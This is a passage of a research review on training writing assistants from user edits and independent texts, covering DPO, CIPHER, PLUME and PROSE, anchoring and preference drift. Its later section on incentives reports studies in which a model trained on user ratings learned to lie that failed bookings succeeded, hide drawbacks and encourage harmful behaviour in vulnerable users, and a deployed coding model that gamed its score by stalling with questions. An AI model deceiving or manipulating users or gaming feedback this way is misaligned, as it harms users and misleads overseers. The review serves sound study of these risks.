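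Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on summary and email tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and the larger Qwen 3 32B simulated the users who edited them. The user had several stated preferences for each kind of document, such as brevity, bullet points and parallel structure. A *strong user* applied all of them in every edit. A *weak user* applied a random selection each time, like someone who makes only a few changes.

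The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user and trained separate models on each set. They tested every model on 200 new tasks, always with the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance over three runs, as a fraction of the draft's length. The column headings show which kind of user made the training edits.

| Method | Summaries: strong user | Summaries: weak user | Emails: strong user | Emails: weak user |
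|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both formulas combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation largely matched the theory's predictions. On summaries, learning from the strong user's edits reduced editing by over 40%, while learning from the weak user's edits reduced it by almost nothing. The difference between the users was small on emails, so the clearest support for the theory is the single comparison on summaries, where the weak-user result varied a good deal between runs (a standard deviation of 0.19).

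DPO's results are harder to explain. On emails, it did equally well with either user, which is consistent with a theorem that has no term for weak corrections. On summaries, it did worse than no training after learning from the strong user, but better after learning from the weak one. Yuan and colleagues' analysis suggests that the weak user should cause more trouble, because that user's edits presumably left more shared text.

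The cause may be instability in training. Misra and colleagues found that the models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring anything. The drafts also came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each article had only one possible draft. The log therefore could not contain both an edit and its reverse for the same article, although the balance equation assumes that it can.

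The two ensembles are meant to combine the benefits of both methods. One adds the imitation formula to the DPO formula, with a weight the developer chooses. It was by far the best method on summaries, but on emails, after learning from the weak user, it was barely better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest their way of choosing the weight may not have suited the test.

The other ensemble keeps the imitation model, the DPO model and the combined model, and selects one for each new task. It favours the model that has needed the least editing so far, but sometimes tries models it has rarely used. It was never the best method, but in the averages above its largest gap from the best method in any column was about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the combined formula, 0.57 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. Misra and colleagues also report a worst-case figure, averaged over the three runs,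 on which the two ensembles were almost level (0.159 and 0.161), so it is not clear that either is safer. With real users, choosing by edit distance could also favour the model whose faults people tolerate and leave unedited.

The main pattern on summaries held when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user. The imitation models scored 0.49 and 0.77 and the DPO models 0.97 and 0.78, depending on who had made the training edits. This shows the results do not depend on one model's way of editing, though the new user had the same kind of instructions.

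Testing everything on the strong user was a good decision, because a tolerant user would have hidden some of the models' faults. But real deployments have no strong user to check the results with.

The weak user is also less like a real person than it seems. It chooses at random which preferences to act on, so it can overlook question headings in one summary and remove them from the next. Over thousands of edits, every preference leads to some corrections that DPO can learn from. A person who finds headings tedious to remove may leave them in every time, and then DPO and imitation would have no evidence against the headings, no matter how large the log. Misra and colleagues say that their weak and strong users have the same ideal text and differ in how quickly their edits approach it. That description doesn't fit a person who always tolerates the same fault, because their edits would never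 reach the ideal text.

Some of the trained models' errors were unrelated to tolerance. In one printed example, the combined model wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted an inquisitive summary with foreshadowing and emojis. In another, it wrote ordinary prose for a user who wanted questions. The drafting model had received no preferences, so the most likely explanation is that training led the combined model to confuse one kind of document with another, much as CIPHER sometimes retrieved the wrong entries.

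No people took part in these experiments, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with human editors to future work.

### Edits by paid writers

In other work, people have edited machine text for training because they were paid to, not because they needed the text. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) recruited 18 professional writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and literary non-fiction generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, guided by a list of seven kinds of fault, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition.

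Chakrabarty and colleagues propose using each edited paragraph as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one. In the usual comparison of two machine responses, both may be full of clichés, and they may differ in so many ways that the annotator's choice is hard to interpret. An edited paragraph differs from its original only where a writer thought a change was needed. In a separate comparison, experts generally ranked the writer-edited versions first, the model-edited versions second, and the unedited paragraphs last.

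These edits should leave in fewer faults than the edits of someone who just needs to send an email, because the writers were experts, they had a list of what to look for, and editing was their whole job. But the list also directs their attention, so they may leave in faults that aren't on it. Editing can also improve a paragraph greatly without turning it into what the writer would have produced alone. In one of the examples, a narrator has a regular dinner with her father, and the writer added that the dinners began two years earlier, after her mother's death. That makes the story more specific, but the restaurant, the father and the visits every other Thursday were already in the draft.

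According to *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, the writers could also score each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. These scores would help distinguish good texts from those that are only better than the draft, which an ordinary edit log cannot do. A developer could then train the model to imitate only the high-scoring final texts and use the rest as comparisons.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes models trained on these pairs to judge which of two paragraphs is better written. Each pair appears in both orders, so that a model can't succeed by always picking the second paragraph. A feature that survived editing is in both paragraphs, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. The model may therefore be good at recognising the faults that the writers removed but not the ones they left.

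In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked in a response as well as those they disliked, and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. In each pair of consecutive versions, the later one counted as preferred. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two responses, or on pairs in which the model had rewritten the whole response at once.

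Annotators' marks distinguish a passage that an annotator liked from one that nobody marked, which an edit log can't do. But the training pairs come from the rewriting, so a liked passage appears in both versions, and comparing the versions provides little information about it. The marks also reflect the annotator's taste, which may help improve a model in general but isn't evidence of what a particular user would have wanted to keep.

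## How an error in one draft carries over to later rounds

Over many rounds of drafting and editing, an error in the first draft may shrink, persist, or stop mattering because the user has come to accept it. A model with a single number shows when each happens. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A gap that closes slowly

Suppose that formality runs from 0 to 10. A writer wants their emails at 3, but the assistant's first draft is at 8, which is a gap of 5. The correction share α is 0.3, so the writer edits the draft 30% of the way to what they want and sends the email at 6.5. The assistant takes 6.5 as its new estimate and writes the next draft at that level. If *g*ₜ is the gap between the draft and the preference in round *t*, then

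*g*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)*g*ₜ.

The gap shrinks from 5 to 3.5, then to 2.45, and is about 0.14 after ten rounds of editing. It tends to zero, so anchoring alone slows learning here but doesn't prevent it. This agrees with Misra and colleagues' result that editing brings texts closer to the ideal.

This happens only because the writer always corrects the same share of the gap. If they instead stop at the first acceptable value, as Epley and Gilovich proposed people do when adjusting estimates, the error can last. A writer who accepts anything from 2 to 4 will bring the first draft down to 4. The next draft starts at 4 and the writer leaves it alone, so the log records no edits even though the draft is still one point too formal. The correction share may also be zero for some features, such as question headings that a writer never bothers to remove.

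### Errors that last

Now suppose the assistant treats any edit of at most 1 point as approval and keeps its own estimate, as CIPHER does with small edits. The writer's first two edits are 1.5 and 1.05 points, so the draft moves from 8 to 6.5 and then to 5.45. The gap is now 2.45, so the third edit is 30% of that, or about 0.74 points. The assistant counts this edit as approval and writes the next draft at 5.45 again. The writer then makes the same edit every round, and the draft never improves.

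Learning stops when α*g* is no larger than the tolerance. With these numbers, that happens for any gap up to 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points. If the writer corrected drafts fully, only gaps of up to 1 point could persist. Small edits may also be typical. Röttger and colleagues planned to analyse edit distance, but their writers' edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that they recorded only whether a writer had made any.

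An error can also last because the assistant keeps returning to its old habits. Many assistants start each task from the same underlying model, and DPO penalises a new model for moving away from the one that wrote the drafts. Suppose that each new draft is a weighted average, with a weight ρ of 0.2 on the first draft and 0.8 on the latest final text. Then

*g*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)(1 − α)*g*ₜ + ρ*g*₁.

The gap stops changing when *g*ₜ₊₁ equals *g*ₜ. Solving for that value gives

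*g* = *g*₁ × ρ / (ρ + α − ρα).

With these numbers the fraction is 0.2/0.44, so the lasting gap is about 2.27 and the draft settles at 5.27. If the writer corrected every draft fully, α would be 1, the fraction would be ρ, and the lasting gap would be 1, so partial correction more than doubles the gap.

Finally, suppose that the assistant has neither of these faults but the writer's preference changes, as some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said theirs had. Each time the writer finishes a text, their preference moves 10% of the way towards it. The first email goes out at 6.5, so the preference rises from 3 to 3.35. Editing leaves 70% of the gap, and the change in preference removes a tenth of what is left, so

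*g*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9 × 0.7 × *g*ₜ = 0.63*g*ₜ.

The gap tends to zero and editing stops. But the writer's preference rises by 0.07*g*ₜ in every round, and the gaps add up to 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5, so the preference rises by about 0.95 in total. The draft and the preference meet near 3.95, and the assistant never learns that the writer originally wanted 3.

The table shows how much the writer edits in each case.

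| Case | Edit in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run | Draft settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correction only | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0 | 3 |
| Small edits count as approval | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 5.45 |
| Drafts return towards the first | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 5.27 |
| Preference moves towards final texts | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0 | 3.95 |

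Editing falls by at least half in every case, and it falls fastest when the writer's preference changes. A developer who saw only the edits would judge the assistant in that case the best of the four, but only the assistant in the first row learns what the writer wanted at the start. A decline in editing therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant has learned a user's preferences.

The last two complications are much worse together than separately. If drafts keep returning towards 8 and the writer's preference keeps moving towards the final texts, both can settle only at 8, so the writer ends up wanting exactly what the first draft contained. This happens slowly (after 20 rounds the writer wants about 5.5), and only because nothing in the model holds the preference in place. Other people's emails and responses from recipients also shape a real writer's preference.

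Some evidence suggests that preferences don't drift so easily. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread their own descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the description still represented their preferences. When asked to edit it until it reflected their current preferences, 46.8% changed something. But the old description acted as a draft, so this method could make preferences look more stable than they are. The descriptions were also about AI behaviour in general, and a person's views on that could stay the same for years while their emails became more formal.

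### Ratings that follow the prediction

Recommender systems have a similar loop, and researchers have studied it for longer. A system predicts how many stars a user will give a film and displays the prediction. The user watches the film and rates it, and the system learns from the rating. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the displayed prediction. On a five-star scale, changing the prediction by one star moved the user's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction.

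The effect appeared for films, television shows, songs and jokes. It appeared even when people had just watched the show they were rating, so poor memory can't fully explain it. When participants could name their own price for songs, one extra star in the displayed prediction raised their offers by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

In the model's terms, these users have a correction share of about 0.65, much higher than the invented 0.3. If they rated the same film repeatedly and each rating became the next prediction, an error of one star would shrink to 0.35 stars and then to 0.12. But people usually rate a film once, and the system uses that rating to predict what they will think of other films, so the error can spread to new predictions before anyone can correct it. An error about formality could spread from emails to letters in the same way.

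Adomavicius and colleagues also tested seven ways to display the prediction. None removed the effect, but it was smaller when users saw a graphic and answered with a number, and larger when the prediction and the answer had the same format. Lists of recommended items had no detectable effect if they didn't show predicted ratings. A draft has the same format as the text the user has to produce, so its effect may also be larger.

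Those experiments cover one round. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2022) simulated many rounds, with biased ratings going back to the system as training data. Predictions became less accurate over time, and users consumed less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionately more damage than small ones. Deliberately changing the recommendations for a few items, even briefly, had long-lasting effects. The journal version adds that a system is unlikely to remove the bias using past ratings alone. An edit log has a similar problem, because it doesn't contain what the user would have written without the draft.

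In the one-number model, the assistant copies the level of the final text exactly, but a trained system may exaggerate it. A neural network did this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

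Glickman and Sharot traced the exaggeration to noise in the answers. A network trained on correct answers with a 3% bias towards "sad" reproduced the 3% bias, but one trained on random answers with the same bias classified every group as sad. If edits are as inconsistent as these quick judgements, a system that learns from them might turn a slight bias in the final texts into a strong one.

A new group of participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer after each judgement, and could change their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. Both figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they had picked up its bias. There was no such increase when the answers came from other people. This is good evidence that people can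 absorb a machine's errors, but the researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they did not complete a second round. People also have less reason to hold on to a view about briefly glimpsed faces than about how they write.

### Models retrained on what people select

Other research looks at models trained on the parts of their own output that people have picked. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model gradually comes to produce what people prefer if it learns only from its own output. This is the optimistic case, like the first row of the table. Zhang and colleagues show that the result can fail when two models also train on each other's output. More human selection for one model can then make that model worse at satisfying its users.

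In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the preferences change too. In each round the model produces several candidates and the user picks one, more likely one that suits their current preference. The next model trains on the chosen candidates. The user's preference then moves partway towards the new model's average output.

If the model trains only on chosen candidates, the process can end with the model producing only one kind of output and the user wanting only that kind. Wei and colleagues prove that any kind can become the only one left if it starts with a large enough lead. When the kinds have nothing in common, the proof requires that kind to already make up more than seven-eighths of the output and the user to already nearly prefer it.

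The same thing happened in an experiment with an image model whose initial output was much more balanced. About 10% of its images showed aeroplanes at first, but after 20 rounds with a simulated user who initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% did. When the user initially preferred cats, the model shifted towards cats instead. In both cases, the model learned the right preference but greatly exaggerated it. Similarly, if someone picks the bulleted version of most summaries, an assistant might end up using bullet points where they don't belong, such as in apologies.

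The outcome changes when the developer mixes in enough *reference data*, a fixed collection that doesn't depend on the user. When 90% of the images in every round were reference images, the model kept producing all ten kinds in roughly equal amounts, whichever kind the user preferred at first. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model and the preference always reach the same end point, whatever the user originally wanted. That end point depends on the reference data and how much of it there is. The one-number model behaved the same way when the pull towards the first draft and the changing preference acted together.

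The loop is stable under these conditions because the user's original preference stops mattering, which defeats the purpose of a personal writing assistant. The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment. For the sharpness of choice the researchers gave their simulated user, their formula would allow about one chosen image for every ten billion in the training data, but the experiment used one in ten. The researchers do say, however, that the formula's constants are worst-case values.

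They also propose choosing reference data that steers the model and its users towards an end point that keeps certain features. In their example, they aimed to keep rare kinds of image from disappearing. A developer could use the same method to decide what users come to like.

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers calculated the user's preference with a formula that assumes it moves towards the model's output. Picking a candidate also differs from editing, because a person who can only pick can't remove something they dislike if every candidate contains it.

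### The incentive to change the user

So far the user's preference has changed only as a side effect, but in the one-number model the change benefits the assistant by reducing the total amount of editing. When each final text becomes the next draft, that total equals the distance the draft moves. With a fixed preference, the draft moves from 8 to 3 and the user makes 5 points of edits. When the preference moves 10% of the way towards each final text, the draft stops near 3.95 and the edits total 4.05. If more persuasive drafts moved the preference 30% of the way each time, the draft and the preference would meet near 5.06 and the edits would total 2.94. A system that tries different ways of drafting and keeps those that lead to the least editing could therefore learn to persuade users without anyone intending it.

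Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this incentive in general. The usual mathematical description of a decision problem has states, actions, and a fixed reward for each step. They add a variable θₜ for the person's state of mind at step *t*, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change it. A system that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment then maximises

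Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world, *a*ₜ is the system's action, and *R* is the reward given the state of mind θₜ. Total edit distance over many rounds has the same form, because the cost of each draft depends on what the writer wants in that round.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, and the system loses 100 points, but the exposure turns him into someone who values such material at 100 points each time. If the system plans for more than two steps, its best strategy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general version for a person whose preferences can change permanently. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to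 cause the change.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare a person's preferences with those the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. For a writing assistant, that would mean comparing the writer with the same writer working without drafts. By this definition, teaching someone to write better also counts as influence, so influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad.

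One response is to have the system consider only one draft at a time. This removes its reason to change the user's preferences for the sake of later rounds, but it can still gain from influence that has an immediate effect. The researchers' example is clickbait, which attracts a click now and damages the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it. An assistant scored on one draft at a time might add a note that formal language is standard for this kind of email. The writer would then make fewer changes, whether or not the note was true.

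Another response is to hold the system to the preference the user had at the start. The assistant would keep writing at 3 even after the user took a job that called for 6 and was glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that the user would not want, and others are so cautious that in many of the examples the system should do nothing.

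*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise called *bounded influence*, which limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences from a baseline, both in one step and in total. This would let a writer pick up some habits from an assistant. It also requires someone to choose the baseline and measure how far the writer's preferences have moved from it, and edits don't reveal that distance.

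An incentive matters only if the model learns to act on it during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The model's behaviour was almost entirely harmless at first, but it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, because in that simulation users who went ahead gave higher ratings afterwards.

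In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage the behaviour in them, while behaving properly with the rest. Further safety training and using another model to filter the conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

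These results show that a model can learn harmful ways to raise its score within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the results don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. They are also limited evidence about changing preferences, because the users who wanted encouragement wanted it from the start, and those with failed bookings were deceived about a fact. The unsure users are the closest parallel to a writer whose preference changes, but the researchers call that simulation unrealistic.

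### Evidence from assistants in use

The nearest deployed example is Cursor's programming assistant. Cursor describes retraining the assistant's model, Composer, about every five hours on signals from users. In a comparative test with users, the assistant's changes to code were 2.28% more likely to stay in place, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Better code would produce both results, but a programmer may also have kept code, like any other part of a draft, because they tolerated it or missed a fault in it.

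The company also found that its model had learned to game the score by asking unnecessary questions to put off making changes, according to a summary on daily.dev. This lowers the number of corrections because the user has nothing to correct, but the model neither learns the user's preference nor changes it. A writing assistant trained to reduce edits might similarly produce short, vague drafts.

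People who use AI may also become more inclined to use it again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, although they made that choice immediately afterwards. Baumler and colleagues found that after one session of writing and editing, participants were more willing than before to use AI where personal style matters. Both results concern whether people choose AI help, and neither shows that a user came to want a different kind of text because the change benefited an assistant.

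No published study appears to have shown that training a writing assistant to reduce users' editing leads it to shift their preferences towards its drafts. Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues simulated users with fixed preferences, which could not have moved towards the drafts. The assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment did shift people's stated attitudes, but the researchers had chosen its opinions, and it did not learn from the writers' edits. To test for the effect, researchers would have to follow two groups of writers over many rounds, one using an assistant trained to reduce their editing and the other using an assistant without that training.

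## Having the user write without a draft

The most direct way to keep an assistant's draft from shaping the user's text is not to show it to them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took this approach in their PLUME benchmark, where the user and the assistant each complete the same task without seeing the other's work. The system then compares the two texts to infer what the user wants. In the one-number model of formality, this is like having a correction share of 1, because an error in the assistant's text can't carry over into the user's.

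### How PLUME differs from PRELUDE

PLUME (Preference Learning from User Memos and Emails) keeps the summary and email tasks from PRELUDE, Gao and colleagues' editing benchmark. GPT-4o plays five users who want summaries and four who want emails. Each user has four preferences and writes five texts. The system is told which user it is working for, so it doesn't have to infer from the topic which preferences apply.

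Having the user write without a draft helps most clearly with features that appear in both the assistant's text and the user's. For example, question headings in an edited draft may have come from the assistant, but the user must have added any that appear in a text they wrote alone.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give four reasons for removing editing:

- The system can learn from every text the user writes, unless its own text is identical.
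- Nobody has to decide whether a draft is bad enough to need editing.
- Scores distinguish better between methods, because a draft no longer gets a perfect score just for being acceptable.
- The assistant can't influence what the user writes.

Only the last reason concerns contamination. The others are mainly objections to how PRELUDE's simulated user edits drafts, and a developer could address them by giving that user more realistic editing habits.

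Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues support the claim about influence with only the hot dog example. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, add some evidence from people. Their participants revised ten machine-written summaries for either young children or busy managers, and often cut parts without rephrasing the rest. Gröner and Chiou think this supports the argument that a draft encourages people to make the fewest changes that will do. But they also told participants not to take too long, and cutting is a reasonable way to edit for a manager who has 30 seconds to read.

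PLUME also changes the users' preferences. Some of PRELUDE's preferences, such as "clear", describe what language models do anyway, and four of the five summary users want something like "short" or "brief". PLUME's preferences are deliberately unusual. For example, the user who reads encyclopedia articles wants brief bullet points with parallel structure in PRELUDE, but rhymes, modern slang, semicolons and the style of a screenplay in PLUME.

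Such preferences are easy to detect, but a system's score on them also depends on whether its model can write in odd styles. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, reused PLUME's preferences to study steering vectors, which change a model's style by adding numbers to its internal activity as it writes. Rhyme and screenplay form were among the hardest styles to produce in both small models they tested, even though they had made a vector for each style. A low score on such a preference may therefore mean that the system inferred the preference correctly but couldn't write in that style.

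### Measuring success without edits

PRELUDE scores a system by how much the user has to edit. The user edits nothing in PLUME, so PLUME needs a different measure. It uses three short texts about hot dogs to show why the edit distance between the assistant's text and the user's would be a poor one.

GPT-4o wrote two of the texts when told to use a haiku, and the third when told to use a single short sentence. One haiku begins "A sausage in bun" and the other "Grilled or steamed sausage", and they share few words besides "sausage". The edit distance is 17 between the two haikus and 16 between the first haiku and the plain sentence, so by this measure the first haiku is slightly closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. A language model asked whether each text follows the haiku instruction gives both haikus the highest score and the sentence the lowest.

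PLUME therefore uses GPT-4o as a judge to rate the assistant's text on each of the user's true preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts the preference) to 2 (clearly exhibits it). The text's score is the average rating.

To compare the measures, the researchers gave assistants every subset of a user's true preferences, from none to all, and had each assistant write several texts. Assistants that know more of the preferences should score better on a good measure. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with PRELUDE's own measure of how accurate the preferences were. The correlation should be negative for the edit distances, since more accurate preferences should mean less editing.

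| Measure of the text | User edits the draft | User writes from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| Judged score | 0.42 | 0.45 |

When the user writes without a draft, the correlation for edit distance almost disappears, while the one for the judged score hardly changes. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that the correlation for edit distance weakened similarly, from −0.35 to −0.03. The correlation for the judged score fell slightly there, from 0.46 to 0.44, so its small rise in the later version is probably not meaningful.

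The edit distance between an assistant's draft and the user's edited version measures only what the user changed. When users write without a draft, their wording differs from the assistant's even if both texts follow the same preferences, and these chance differences make it hard to see the ones that come from preferences. Edit distance is therefore most useful when users keep most of the draft, which is also when the final text is the weakest evidence of what they want.

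The correlations concern how to score a system. They don't show whether a system learns more from edited drafts or from unaided texts.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticise PRELUDE's accuracy measure. It checks only which document type's preferences a description most resembles, so a half-right description can score as well as a complete one. When they ran PRELUDE's email task, an assistant with no description had an accuracy of 25%, while one version of CIPHER had 3%, although its emails fitted the users' preferences better. They suggest that the preferences overlap too much for the measure to work. In PLUME, GPT-4o instead rates how similar the inferred description is to the true one, from 0 to 4. These ratings have a correlation of 0.73 with the judged scores of the texts, though some of the agreement may come from using the same model for both.

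PLUME keeps the assistant's habits out of the user's texts, but its main score, the judged one, would barely change if they got in. The score checks whether the text has what the user wants, but deducts nothing for unwanted additions unless they conflict with a preference. The edited hot dog summary would score well, because its leftover question headings don't contradict the style its user wanted.

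The judge also needs the user's true preferences. Researchers have these when they invent the user, but a company with real users doesn't, so it can't calculate the score.

### How PROSE infers a description

PROSE is the method that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed alongside PLUME. Like CIPHER, it produces a written description of the user's preferences, but it tests and revises the description before storing it. For each new task it goes through the following steps:

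1. It retrieves up to three of the user's earlier texts for similar tasks, along with the preferences it inferred from them. A language model merges these preferences into one description and completes the task by following it.
2. The model compares its text with the one the user wrote independently, and revises the description to reduce the differences.
3. The model writes a new text from the revised description and compares again. This continues until the texts match, the description stops changing, or the model has made five revisions.
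4. The model splits every version of the description into components, such as "use emojis" and "use alliterations".
5. It rates how well the user's relevant earlier texts support each component, from −2 to 2, and drops any component whose average is below a threshold.
6. It stores the task, the user's text and the remaining components.

PROSE keeps the user's texts, so it can check whether the others support an inferred phrase, which CIPHER can't do because it keeps only the phrase. PREDICT, the earlier version of PROSE, had the same basic design, with at most three revisions and a fixed threshold of 0.25. PROSE uses a threshold of 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the model.

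In one printed example of repeated revision, a simulated user wanted summaries in a question-and-answer structure, with personification, archaic language and the style of a podcast. After one comparison, the description of the user's preferences included archaic language and a narrative style, and after the second it included the podcast format. By the fifth, it also included episode titles "evoking transformation and mystery" and a conclusion with "harmony and enlightenment", but still no question-and-answer structure beyond frequent rhetorical questions.

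The model inferred harmony and enlightenment by reading too much into one text. A draft could not have contaminated the inference, because this user never saw one. Removing the draft doesn't prevent this kind of error, and PROSE relies on its fifth step to catch it. In the researchers' logs, that step removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one article. The step sometimes removes too much. In one case it dropped "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user asked them more often than that, and so lost the correct observation that the user asks rhetorical questions.

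The check is useful only if the user's texts are independent of the assistant. If a busy user never removes the assistant's question headings, every final text will seem to confirm that the user likes them. Five texts that the user wrote alone, all with question headings, would be real evidence of that preference.

### What the scores show

The table gives the judged scores in PLUME, averaged over both tasks and four language models. The last column shows how much of the difference between the score with no preferences and the score with the true preferences each method achieved.

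| What the assistant used | Judged score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE with one comparison and no check | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's texts, placed in the prompt | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and the user's texts | 1.49 | 88% |
| The true preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE is 33 percentage points ahead of CIPHER, but most of that lead comes from better instructions to the model. The version of PROSE with one comparison and no check works in essentially the same way as CIPHER, yet is 21 points ahead. Repeated revision and the check add the other 12 points and use about six times as many tokens. The check alone accounts for less than 2 points.

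The assistant's own attempt at the task also contributes little. PROSE scored 0.65 when it inferred preferences from the user's text alone and 0.76 when it could also compare that text with one attempt by the assistant. Most of what it learned therefore came from the user's text, which is encouraging for learning from texts that people wrote without an assistant.

On average, putting the user's earlier texts in the prompt worked better than describing them. It did particularly well on preferences about structure, such as the style of a tweet, while PROSE did better on preferences about tone, such as being sharply critical. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, the two scored almost the same (1.32 for the texts and 1.35 for PROSE). A description uses about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the texts.

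The descriptions improved much less than the texts. On the scale from 0 to 4, PROSE's descriptions averaged 1.49 for similarity to the true preferences, compared with 1.44 for CIPHER's. PROSE's were also much longer. With GPT-4o, its descriptions for summaries averaged about 450 characters, while CIPHER's averaged about 60 and the true preferences 121. A longer description is more likely to include something the user wants, and the judged score doesn't penalize whatever else it includes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have trouble detecting irrelevant preferences.

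Sixteen people, aged 19 to 58, then compared texts from different methods in pairs. They preferred the combination of PROSE and the user's texts to the texts alone in 69.4% of comparisons, and to CIPHER in 91.8%. (The paper calls the winning method "PLUME+ICL", but PLUME is the benchmark, so this is presumably a slip for PROSE.) The result makes it less likely that the combination won only because GPT-4o was the judge. It is weaker evidence about PROSE by itself, which was not one of the options. The participants also judged texts made for four of the simulated users, rather than texts based on their own writing.

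It is therefore unknown how well PROSE would work for real people, and Gröner and Chiou's results give a reason to expect it to do worse than with simulated users. They tested two simplified learning methods, first with GPT-4o editing the drafts and then with 30 people editing them. In the simulation, a single edited example was enough for both methods to beat an assistant that learned nothing. With people, placing past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement over the course of ten summaries. Keeping a running list of preferences did bring improvement, but the researchers distrust this result because everyone in that small group seemed to have only cut sentences.

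Gröner and Chiou conclude that GPT-4o's styles were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made them easier to infer. The summaries it edited for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the ones people edited. Their study is small, and they excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished it, including 16 who had left the first summary unchanged, so they may have removed the people who tolerate drafts most. The study also tested only editing. Still, GPT-4o is likely to be just as consistent when it writes from scratch, and PLUME's instructions are to emphasise its preferences heavily.

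### What the comparison leaves open

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues adapted CIPHER to learn from the users' independent texts, so every learning method in the table learned from the same texts, all written without a draft. PROSE's 33-point lead over CIPHER therefore reflects a difference in how the two methods learn. Because no method learned from edited drafts, the scores don't show how much removing editing helps.

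The researchers also ran PROSE on PRELUDE, with the editing left in. On summaries, PROSE's judged score was 1.18, compared with −0.74 with no preferences and 1.62 with the true ones. That is about 81% of the possible gain, more than the 71% it achieved on summaries in PLUME. On emails, it achieved 34% in PRELUDE and 75% in PLUME. PLUME changed the preferences as well as removing the editing, so neither difference can be attributed to the editing.

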